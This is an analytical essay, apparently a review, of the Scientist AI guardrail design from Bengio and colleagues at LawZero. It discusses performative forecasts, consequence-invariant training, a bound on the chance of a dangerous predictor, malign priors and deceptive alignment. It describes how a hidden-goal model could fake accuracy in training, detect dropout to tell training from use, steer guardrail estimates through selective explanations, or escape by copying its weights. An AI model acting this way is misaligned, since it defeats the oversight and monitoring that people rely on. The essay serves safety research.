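The margin also has to reflect the actual error, which nobody can measure directly without knowing the posterior. Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" for doubt that more calculation could remove, and suggest training a network to estimate it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he has a recipe for doing this. Such an estimate could work well where the Predictor's answers are noisy or contradict one another. It is least reliable when training has missed a theory entirely, because the answers may then agree perfectly and the margin will be too small.

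## Forecasts that change what they forecast

More computing power can bring a Predictor's answers closer to the posterior, but people will still act on those answers, which can change the events they describe. If a central bank announces that a commercial bank will probably suffer a run, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause one. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome being predicted. In their example, a lender that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

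### How a reward for accuracy becomes a reward for influence

Perdomo and colleagues separate two properties that coincide when forecasts have no influence. A *performatively stable* forecast is still the best one after people have reacted to it. A *performatively optimal* forecast gets the best score of any forecast, with each scored after people have reacted to it. They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, heads has a 70 percent chance if the published forecast is 50 percent, and the chance rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. Publishing 75 percent is accurate, because heads then comes up 75 percent of the time. But publishing 83 percent gets a better average squared error (0.183 against 0.188, where lower is better), although heads comes up only 77 percent of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly wrong, but it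 also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters whose reports don't influence the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every such rule, not only squared error, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast does not earn the best expected score.

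A system whose forecasts are scored after release can therefore improve its score either by learning more about the world or by steering it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes this choice for companies that can influence the people they make predictions about. Much of the research on performative prediction looks for models that perform well once their predictions have affected the world, but a Scientist AI would be failing if it improved its score by steering.

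### Two bank runs

Suppose a central bank publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. A high forecast could be self-fulfilling if it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money. It could instead be self-defeating if it prompts the regulator to guarantee deposits, and so could a low forecast if it leads the regulator to relax.

| Published forecast *q* | Chance of a run, self-fulfilling case | Chance of a run, self-defeating case |
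|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 or above | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The self-fulfilling case has two self-consistent forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9. Both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but publishing 0.1 probably leaves the bank safe and publishing 0.9 probably ruins it. The designer has to add another rule for choosing between them. Rewarding accuracy alone could easily favor the worse forecast. If a low forecast left a 20 percent chance of a run instead of 10 percent, the consistent forecasts would be 0.2 and 0.9, with expected errors of 0.16 and 0.09. A system trained on its score after release would learn to publish 0.9, which would probably cause a run.

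In the self-defeating case no forecast is self-consistent, so the designer must publish a number known to be wrong, withhold the forecast or change the question. Publishing 0.5 gives the smallest possible error, 0.4, and leaves a 10 percent chance of a run. Publishing 0.499 gives an error of 0.401 and leaves a 90 percent chance. A rule that minimises the error would pick the better outcome here, but only because its error is 0.001 smaller.

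It works better to forecast the result of each policy separately. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes this solution with a similar example, in which policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast of Covid cases is high. For the bank, the forecast would be 0.9 if the regulator does nothing and 0.1 if it guarantees deposits, and both numbers stay correct whatever the regulator decides. This assumes that the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's decision. If depositors also read it and panic, the forecast again changes the outcome it predicts.

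The self-defeating case also depends on the sudden jump at 0.5. Economists proved in 1954 that if people's reaction to a forecast is continuous, at least one forecast is self-consistent. If the chance of a run fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as the forecast rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But it would leave the bank with an even chance of a run, whereas a false alarm of 0.9 would cut the chance to 0.1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the more general point that calibrated forecasts of this kind can always be found efficiently but are not always desirable.

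### Answers that nobody reads

The oldest proposed remedy is to have the system predict as if nobody would read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle* that works this way. Usually, the system gives its answer, receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later rewards the system according to how closely the answer matched what happened. Since the system is rewarded only for unread answers, it gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to give the outcome it expects if nobody sees the answer.

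Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but stayed well above zero when people did. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company earned 7.8 when people read the forecast. The self-consistent forecast, which would have come true even if people read it, was 10.5.

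Bengio and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2025, in which the AI predicts what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so such a prediction describes the wrong world. The self-defeating bank example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the regulator stays alert when there is no forecast, and the chance of a run is then 0.1. The oracle would forecast 0.1, the regulator would relax, and the chance would rise to 0.9.

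For some warnings, though, it is more useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. An engineer who learns that a bridge would probably fail if nobody read the forecast can repair it. The method also requires an outcome to check. To train an oracle to predict whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

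### Asking what each answer would do

The current design includes direct questions to the Predictor about the effects of its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking during training how probable an event would be *if* the system output *q*, for many values of *q*. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write this as an intervention, do(answer = *q*), which sets the released answer from outside.

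The distinction matters because an answer is also evidence. If a forecaster normally publishes 0.9 only after finding problems in a bank's accounts, a forecast of 0.9 is evidence that the accounts are bad. Setting the forecast to 0.9 by intervention gives no evidence about the accounts and changes only what happens afterwards. The Predictor can therefore separate the effect of the announcement from the usual reasons for it. For the self-fulfilling bank, it should answer 0.1 to the question with do(answer = 0.1) and 0.9 to the question with do(answer = 0.9). Each question has one correct posterior probability, so the Predictor never has to choose between the two forecasts.

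Training must also give the Predictor no reason to favour one. Bengio and colleagues require the score, the network updates and the choice of saved version to depend only on a fixed dataset. Training can include future events as things to predict, but it must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. One construction they offer first scores explanations of past data, then prevents errors in predictions about the future from altering those explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

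### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

Somebody still has to decide which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues assign this to the scaffold, which looks for values that satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(answer = *q*))

If several values satisfy the equation, the scaffold chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. For the self-fulfilling bank, it would publish 0.1. If none do, it can publish the value that comes closest.

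Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different rule, which is to choose the forecast closest to complete uncertainty, regardless of its consequences. In the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from complete uncertainty, so this rule cannot determine which to choose. A rule based on harm can, but only if the designers have specified the right harms.

Heitzig proposes avoiding the choice by reporting a range. A simple version starts with the chance of a run when there is no forecast, then extends the range to include the chances that would result from announcing values already in it, until it stops growing. For the self-fulfilling bank, a 0.3 chance of a run without a forecast gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3, and a 0.6 chance gives 0.6 to 0.9. The method assumes that announcing a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than announcing the individual values in it.

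Both ranges leave out one of the two self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig's alternative includes every such forecast. Here it gives a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which favors neither forecast but gives depositors very little information. The method has the advantage of always giving an answer, even for the self-defeating bank. The designer still has to choose between the narrower and the wider rule, but after that the system has no choices left to make.

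### Consequence invariance

Bengio and colleagues turn consequence invariance, the rule that training never favours a Predictor for what its answers bring about, into a precise definition by shuffling possible futures. A shuffle, σ, leaves the past unchanged and exchanges future events for counterparts in a way that preserves all prior probabilities. If someone is going to toss a fair coin next year, for example, a shuffle might swap heads with tails, along with everything that follows from each. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

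Q(*y* | *x*) = Q(σ*y* | σ*x*)

The ideal posterior has this property, because a shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also has it, so the property guarantees neutrality but not accuracy. A partly trained network will almost certainly lack it, because its errors will not be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process. The objective must give a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score, and training must be as likely to make a given change to the Predictor as to make the matching change to its counterpart. A reward for answers that lead to heads would break this rule, because swapping heads with tails would change which Predictors received the reward. In the safety bound, the requirement supports the assumption that training does not make dangerous Predictors much more common.

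### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the property with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, kept between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. With the inequality as printed in the paper, a forecast of 0.7 instead produces a 0.3 chance, and only a forecast of 0.5 is correct. Reversing the inequality makes it match the surrounding text, and the argument from symmetry works either way.

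A forecaster could use this power to move the marker to +10 and keep it nearby by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker is left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, so no test of calibration would reveal the steering.

Consequence invariance rules it out. One shuffle swaps left with right in all future steps, and the Predictor must treat mirror-image positions in mirror-image ways:

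Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*)

To steer towards +10, the forecaster needs to publish 0.75 at both +5 and −5. But if an invariant Predictor gives 0.75 at +5, it must give 0.25 at −5.

This protection is incomplete. A Predictor that pushes the marker towards 0 from both sides satisfies the equation, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the symmetry would not help if 0 were the dangerous position. A Predictor could also push the marker away from 0 on both sides, sending it far left or far right without favouring either. The symmetry would not help there if both extremes were harmful.

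More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and a random draw made after the system's release sets the starting point. Shuffles can turn any position into any other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer towards a particular one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, but they do not analyse this.

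Real events may have few useful symmetries. In the simple self-fulfilling bank example, swapping "run" with "no run" and each forecast *q* with 1 − *q* leaves the example unchanged, except when the forecast is exactly 0.5. In a real economy, a run closes branches and costs people their savings, while a week without a run has no equivalent effects. Bengio and colleagues can still shuffle the random noise behind future events, but it is unclear how well this protects against steering towards a particular kind of disaster.

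### Influence that returns by other routes

Training on a fixed dataset keeps a system's answers from affecting that training run, but the larger datasets for later runs may describe a world that earlier answers changed. Oesterheld and colleagues give a smooth version of the self-fulfilling bank example, in which a forecast matches the resulting probability of a bank run at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If each new system predicted the rate of bank runs that followed the previous system's forecasts, a first forecast of 0.59 would lead over successive versions towards 0.1, and one of 0.61 towards 0.9. The difference of 0.02 would eventually determine whether a bank run was likely, even though no training run had rewarded one.

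A Scientist AI could avoid this if its data recorded which forecast depositors had read, because it could then attribute the later runs partly to the forecast. Without that record, it might conclude that the banks had been weak all along.

Developers can also reintroduce the reward by choosing between finished systems. The 2026 paper forbids choosing among saved versions by their accuracy after release, but a company will want to keep the product whose forecasts came true. If one system publishes 0.2 for a bank and another publishes 0.9, and both forecasts fulfil themselves, the system that causes more runs will have the better record. Choosing between a few products exerts much less pressure than millions of training updates, but over many generations it would favour steering. Developers could reduce the problem by comparing forecasts that nobody had read, an approach similar to Armstrong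 and O'Rourke's erasures.

Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariant training is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from a system's answers alone. To show that the Predictor violates this invariance, an auditor would have to find a symmetry that moves the event in question and show that the answers do not respect it. Inspecting the training code and data is more promising, since the designers hope to build an objective that has the property by definition. But inspection requires the developer's cooperation, and it would not reveal why a company chose one product over another.

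Even with perfectly neutral training, the scaffold needs estimates of how people would react to answers it never releases. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the accuracy of these estimates "remains an open problem". Heitzig raises the same difficulty, which arises because only the released answer can be compared with an outcome. If the central bank publishes 0.1 and the week passes quietly, nobody learns what would have happened if it had published 0.9.

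Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. For low-stakes questions, developers could also vary the published answers at random and measure the effects. Developers would learn little from either method about how frightened depositors behave, and no central bank would publish random forecasts of a bank run to measure their effects.

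## Whether a trained predictor could still hide goals

Consequence invariance keeps developers from rewarding a Predictor for what its answers bring about, but a network might still pick up a goal by accident and conceal it. In January, Bengio told the business magazine Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero said in July, when it announced its formal safety argument, that training gives the Predictor no incentive to influence what happens next. That claim is about training, so Bengio and colleagues need further arguments to show that the resulting network has no goal. They offer one for a perfectly trained Predictor and another for the flawed networks that training will produce in practice.

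### One correct answer to every question

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reasoned that a hidden agenda can affect a network's answers only where training leaves more than one answer optimal. If two answers to a question both earned the best possible score, the agenda could determine which one the network gave, and training would never correct it. They therefore want a training objective with a single optimum, the posterior, where the prior and the data determine every answer.

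The 2026 paper states this as a condition on the training objective *J*, which must be zero for the posterior Pₙ and greater than zero for any Predictor that differs from Pₙ on any question. The condition constrains the Predictor's answers but not how it computes them. A network at the optimum might therefore contain something that plans, but the plan could not change any answer.

The argument depends on three conditions, none of which is guaranteed: every question must have a definite posterior probability, training must reach the optimum on all the questions that matter, and the posterior itself must be free of manipulation.

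A conditional probability is a ratio, P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* and *y*) / P(*x*). If *x* is impossible, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the objective. Every statement in the dataset has a posterior probability of 1, so a question that contradicts one of them has no correct answer. Suppose the dataset includes the statement that a laboratory trained the Predictor in March, and a user asks how an election would go if the laboratory had never trained it. The network could give any number without penalty. Bengio and colleagues noticed this risk in their 2025 proposal to have the system predict a world without itself, and suggested that a second copy check whether releasing the answer might do harm. The 2026 design mostly avoids the problem by asking about answers that the scaffold has not yet released, so the questions don't contradict the dataset.

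The 2025 paper's remedy is to exclude inconsistent questions. This is easy when the contradiction is obvious, but a question might assume that an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the question is inconsistent without anyone knowing it.

Far more often, a question has a definite answer that training never checked. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, and no training run can sample more than a tiny fraction of them. Two networks might agree on every question that training checked but disagree whenever a question contains some unusual phrase. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on some rare questions. Their convergence argument covers the questions people are likely to ask, but a guardrail must also be right about very unlikely ones, which hopefully include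 questions about proposals to synthesise a new pathogen.

A reader of the summary that Bengio and colleagues posted online in 2025 objected that several world models might fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers. The reader argued that a superintelligent system could pick the model it preferred without anyone being able to tell. A Predictor exactly at the optimum has to average over the models, so it can't do this, but one slightly away from the optimum can, and its answers might still pass every consistency check.

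### Manipulators inside the prior

The posterior might also be bad to approximate. In 2016 Paul Christiano described how this could arise from a prior that gives some weight to every possible program and more to shorter ones. Some short programs describe the physics of a universe in which intelligent life evolves. Beings in that universe might work out that someone elsewhere uses such a prior to make decisions. They could then produce output that matches that person's data perfectly for years and departs from it when they choose.

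The theory "simulate this other universe and read its output at this conspicuous spot" would fit all the data so far. It might be shorter than the correct theory, which has to specify where in our own universe the data come from.

The argument applies to the kind of prior that Bengio and colleagues propose, although it sounds far-fetched. They replied in 2025 that hidden goals take extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits would divide a theory's prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and real agency would probably need many more. They added that a network with limited computing power would have to use some of it on the agent's plans, which would make its other predictions worse.

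The point about bits doesn't answer Christiano's argument. It counts the extra bits needed to add an agent to a theory that lacks one, but Christiano's agents evolve from the physics and need no separate description. The point about computing is much better, since no real network could simulate a universe until life appears in it. But it applies only to the trained network, and the single-optimum argument relies on the ideal posterior, which has no computing limit. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that the threat needed more research.

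They replied in 2026 that a theory about a malicious agent would raise the estimate of harm. That is right for a theory that openly predicts harm, but Christiano's manipulators would more likely want a false forecast of safety. Suppose honest theories give an action a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, a manipulative theory gives it zero, and the guardrail blocks anything above 1 percent. If the manipulative theory has a tenth of the posterior probability, the estimate falls only to 27 percent. The action would be approved only if that theory had about 97 percent of the posterior, 29 times as much as all the honest theories together. If it fitted the data no better than they did, it would need an advantage of nearly five bits in the prior.

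Averaging therefore protects well against unlikely theories that wrongly predict safety. It protects much less against false alarms, because a theory with 1 percent of the posterior probability could block a harmless action by predicting certain disaster.

If a manipulative theory did dominate the posterior, the formal safety argument would not reveal it, because that argument measures danger by how much harm the posterior predicts, and this posterior would predict very little.

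### Optimizers inside the network

No real network will match the posterior exactly, so a hidden goal could also lie in the difference between its output and the posterior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard account of how this might happen. Training searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search, considering options and picking the best by some standard of its own. Such a network is an *inner optimizer*. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who pursue many other things and use contraception.

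Some kind of search would help a Predictor, since it is hard to forecast the result of a chess match without looking for good moves, or to judge a conjecture without looking for a proof. This search is harmless if the network uses it only to find accurate answers. The worry is that a network could have a different goal and work out that giving accurate answers during training will protect it from being changed. Such a network would score very well. Hubinger and colleagues called this possibility *deceptive alignment*.

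Parts of the Scientist AI design make hidden goals less likely. Training doesn't reward the network for results in the world, so it never directly favours a network that pursues them. LawZero also points to Anthropic's finding that training on text about bad behaviour makes AI models more likely to behave that way. A Predictor should be less prone to this, because its contextualized data present such text as something a particular person wrote.

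The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a hidden agent would therefore have to work out its situation again each time, from that question alone. This would handicap an agent whose plan depends on earlier events. But copies of a network can coordinate without memory or messages because they all have the same weights. For example, a network that has learned to understate the danger of anything that weakens human oversight will do so across separate conversations.

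In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that an inner optimizer could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that a dangerous Predictor, whatever went wrong inside the network, would have to misjudge harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few Predictors behave this way. Bengio made an early version of this argument in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he said that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of all predictors.

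### The theorem

The 2026 theorem turns this into a bound. The designers choose a harmful event, *H*, and compare its odds when the scaffold uses the Predictor behind its guardrail with its odds when the scaffold never releases an answer. The Predictor is *dangerous* if using it raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, *A*_safe. For example, with a limit of log 2 and a background risk of one in a million, a Predictor is dangerous if it raises the risk above about two in a million. The definition doesn't depend on goals, so a Predictor with an accidental blind spot can be just as dangerous as one with hidden goals.

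Next, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow *loss bands* according to their score on the training objective. They define two quantities.

- *R*_shell describes networks with random starting weights. In each band, some fraction of these networks is dangerous, and *R*_shell is the largest such fraction in any band.
- *C*_bad describes training. It is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band.

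The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

An invented example with three bands shows why.

| Loss band | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous fraction, random networks | Dangerous fraction, trained networks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| Middle | 30% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 times |
| Low | 60% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 times |

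Here *R*_shell is 0.2 percent and *C*_bad is 4, so the bound is 0.8 percent. The actual chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the trained fractions, weighted by the chance of being in each band: 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.48 percent. The proof is that each trained fraction is at most 4 times a number that is at most 0.2 percent, so neither the fractions nor their average can exceed 0.8 percent.

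Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the reader accepts the condition on *C*_bad. That condition is very weak, requiring only that *C*_bad be finite. If training raised the dangerous fraction in the low band from 0.2 to 60 percent, *C*_bad would be 300 and the bound would be 60 percent. The theorem would still be true, but nobody should use the Predictor. Any reassurance has to come from separate reasons to think that *C*_bad and the initial dangerous fraction are small, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

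Readers who doubt the condition can use a simpler result in the paper's appendix, which doesn't need *C*_bad. As training continues, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guardrail approaches the one that the posterior would provide. If the posterior's guardrail keeps the total risk of a deployment within the limit, the Predictor's eventually will too. But the result assumes that training continues indefinitely, and people will use a Predictor whose training has stopped.

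### Ten thousand errors or one flaw

To show why *R*_shell might be tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause a gradual decline in 100 initially healthy users, the Predictor must wrongly approve 100 replies for each user, which makes 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

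The number depends entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 fails to recognise that many small steps, each harmless in itself, can together harm a person. That single flaw would cause it to make all 10,000 errors. The chance of any given error could still be one in 100 across all Predictors, but at least one Predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous.

We should expect shared flaws of this kind in a neural network, because it answers every question with the same weights. Bengio and colleagues say that their calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This is true, since *R*_shell is defined as the actual fraction, which already reflects any shared flaws. But without independence, the example gives no reason to believe that the fraction is small.

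The paper's appendix gives a more careful geometric argument, which represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Predictors in the same loss band have arrows of similar length that point in different directions. For a Predictor to be dangerous, an unusually large share of its arrow's squared length must lie in the few dimensions that matter for the harm.

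If arrows are equally likely to point anywhere, this is extremely rare. With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1 percent, and by the paper's formula the chance of a share of 2 percent or more is below about 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. But if shared weights tie the answers together so closely that there are only 100 independent directions, one of which matters, the average share is still 1 percent and the chance of reaching 2 percent rises to about 16 percent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if harmful errors line up with directions in which the training objective hardly changes.

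One such direction might lower the harm estimates on a few of the questions that a guardrail asks. The design requires training to give these questions some weight. For example, they might get 1 percent of the total weight, and the flaw might lower the estimated probability of harm from 5 percent to 0.5 percent on one in 1,000 of them. If the objective measures relative entropy, the penalty is about 0.07 on each affected question, but only about 0.0000007 when averaged over all the training questions. A Predictor with this flaw could easily fall in the same loss band as one with no flaw.

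The argument helps even less when a single error is enough to cause harm. At an error rate of one in 100, one Predictor in 100 would approve a given catastrophic action. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. They count escape from human oversight among the harms that require many errors. A slow campaign to persuade operators to switch off monitoring probably would require many, but an AI system might also escape through a single approved command that copies its weights to an outside server.

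### What random networks show about trained ones

A network with random weights seems very unlikely to carry out a complex plan. Bengio and colleagues appeal to this intuition, but they also say they need a stronger claim, that dangerous Predictors remain rare at every level of loss. Almost all random networks give useless answers and have high loss. The extremely rare ones with low loss happen to predict the world about as well as a fully trained system. Nobody has ever seen one at the scale of a modern language model, and the intuition about useless networks doesn't carry over to these low-loss networks.

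One participant in the 2025 forum discussion gave an example of a procedure that people would not consider safer than ordinary training, which is to draw random weights repeatedly until the loss is low. In the low bands, *R*_shell is the chance that this procedure yields a dangerous Predictor.

A 2021 study of small networks by Chris Mingard and colleagues provides a little evidence on how random draws compare with ordinary training. On standard image and text tasks, they estimated how often randomly drawn weights that fit the training data would produce a given pattern of answers, and found that ordinary training produced the same patterns with similar probabilities. If this also held for a Predictor, *C*_bad would be modest, and the system's safety would depend almost entirely on *R*_shell.

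Mingard and colleagues also found that both methods strongly favour simple patterns. This helps if honest prediction is simpler than dishonest prediction, and adding a scheme to accurate knowledge seems to take something extra. But the same bias makes shared flaws more common relative to scattered ones, because "ignore harm that builds up slowly" has a much shorter description than ten thousand unrelated errors. If a flaw took 20 bits to describe, and frequency halved with each extra bit, about one network in a million would have it.

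The size of *R*_shell determines how much *C*_bad matters. If the dangerous fraction were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, training could multiply it by 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ and the result would still be negligible. If it is one in a million, the risk stays below one in 1,000 only if training multiplies that fraction by less than 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C*_bad to be small because a consequence-invariant process contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. It could increase only through an accidental link between danger and something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss. Such a link could arise through inner optimizers. If networks that contain a general search procedure learn faster, training will favour them. If those networks are also more likely to be dangerous, training will make dangerous networks more common without rewarding danger. Nobody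 has measured the strength of this effect in a Predictor.

### An Explainer with an agenda

LawZero allows one component, the Explainer, to be less neutral. Its *Research* page describes the Explainer as "held accountable by a neutral estimator", which is meant to permit creative thought without making the system unsafe. Useful hypotheses are hard to find, and a component that searches for them may come to resemble an agent. But the Explainer only proposes statements, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are.

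The way in which LawZero might train the Explainer makes the resemblance closer. A GFlowNet has the same target as the form of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for variety, which is called *entropy-regularised*. For a score *R*(*x*), it chooses the probabilities π(*x*) that maximise

Σ π(*x*) log *R*(*x*) − Σ π(*x*) log π(*x*)

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. The total is highest when π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/Z, where Z is the sum of the scores. In the example of the dying tomato plants, with scores of 1, 2 and 5, sampling in proportion to the scores gives a total of log 8, or 2.08, while always answering "both" gives log 5, or 1.61.

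The match is exact only if the learner splits the score for "both" between the two routes that lead to it, as a GFlowNet's backward policy does. A learner that gave each route the full score would answer "both" 77 percent of the time instead of 62.5 percent.

A bonus for variety does not make the reward itself harmless, however. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested training the explanation generator to find short explanations that reduce the Predictor's uncertainty, but a persuasive but unsound argument can do that too. They also wanted the statements in each explanation to be jointly probable, which rules out an argument that contradicts itself but not one that leaves out much of the evidence.

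Such arguments could mislead the Predictor only where its probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose that the Predictor, when queried directly, estimates a 4 percent chance that a chatbot reply will harm the user. The Explainer then proposes the statement "the user has close friends", to which the Predictor assigns a probability of 80 percent. The Predictor estimates the risk at 0.5 percent if the statement is true. To be consistent, it should estimate 18 percent if the statement is false, which would make the weighted average 4 percent. If it mistakenly estimates 2 percent, the weighted average is 0.8 percent, and a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold approves the reply.

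An Explainer with a hidden goal would look for these inconsistencies. Suppose 100 different statements give averages that scatter around 4 percent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of the 100 will typically be about 1.5 percent. By proposing only that statement, the Explainer could more than halve the estimated risk, even though the Predictor produced every number.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises inconsistency, including arguments that are plausible at every step but wrong in their conclusion. This is a real deterrent where training has tested the argument. But the Explainer also proposes the statements on which the Predictor trains. If it never proposes a certain statement, training may never correct the Predictor's inconsistencies about it. A scaffold could limit the damage by taking statements from several separately trained Explainers, or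 by acting on the highest estimate instead of the average, which would block more harmless replies.

The theorem treats the Predictor and the Explainer as one system. In the 2026 paper, *Q* stands for the final answer, including any averaging over the Explainer's statements. If a biased Explainer steers those answers into serious harm, the combined system counts as dangerous. *R*_shell and *C*_bad therefore have to be small for the Predictor and the Explainer together, and any reward for persuasive arguments would make it harder to believe that this condition holds.

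### Recognising that training is over

Deceptive alignment requires a network to behave well in training and differently afterwards, so the network needs some way to distinguish the two. The obvious clues are in the text, such as a question that reads like a test. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by LawZero researchers, examines a possible clue outside the text, called *dropout*. Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training and rescales the rest. Developers switch it off when people use the model, so a network that could detect dropout could distinguish training from use.

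The researchers applied either dropout or Gaussian noise (small random amounts added to the internal values) to eight openly available language models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, while each processed a sentence. They then asked the model about the disturbance. When the question was which of two sentences had been disturbed, guessing would have given 50 percent accuracy. Every model reached about 80 percent or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 percent.

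They also showed each model a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, every model said yes at most 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest disturbances tested, most models said yes at least 66 percent of the time for dropout and 95.9 percent for noise. The researchers checked that the disturbance didn't make models say yes to everything by asking questions such as whether an English sentence was in French.

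Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, became steadily more accurate at naming both dropout and noise as the disturbance grew stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, was heavily biased towards answering "dropout". It correctly answered "noise" only 4.4 percent of the time at the weakest setting and 14.5 percent at the strongest. When the labels were replaced with the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", the bias nearly disappeared, and the model identified noise correctly up to 86.7 percent of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the difference from a few labelled examples in the prompt.

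According to their documentation, none of these models was exposed to either disturbance in training. In Olmo3.1-32B, the only one whose training history is public, the ability was already present after the first stage, which trained the model only to predict text. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a simple statistical test on the internal values could distinguish dropout from noise, but they find it puzzling that a model can connect the difference to the right words.

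The experiment shows that models can detect a sign of training, but it doesn't show any model using that sign to deceive. Other evidence suggests that the general ability to recognize training is already common. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its recent models can tell training from deployment, and that the model was aware of the grader in most long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning.

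If a Predictor could detect that it was being trained, the link between its loss and its safety would be weaker. The theorem treats the Predictor as one function with one loss. But a network trained with dropout computes slightly different functions with dropout on and off, and the training loss measures only the first. If the network gave honest harm estimates with dropout on and false ones with it off, its training loss would be as low as an honest network's. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that adding controlled noise during training might lower *C*_bad. They would need to make sure that the network couldn't use the noise to tell that it was being trained.

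Developers can remove this clue by not using dropout. Many makers of recent language models already leave it out, although Microsoft used it in a large model in 2026. Other clues will be harder to remove. For example, a Predictor's training data end on a certain date, so a question that includes genuine documents from after that date strongly suggests that training is over.

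## Estimating harm cautiously to block another system's actions

A guardrail has to stop a harmful action before it happens. Suppose an AI agent that operates a dam proposes to open a gate. The scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that this would flood houses downstream, and blocks the action if it is above a threshold. LawZero wants the system to take account of the agent's responses and history as well as the proposed action.

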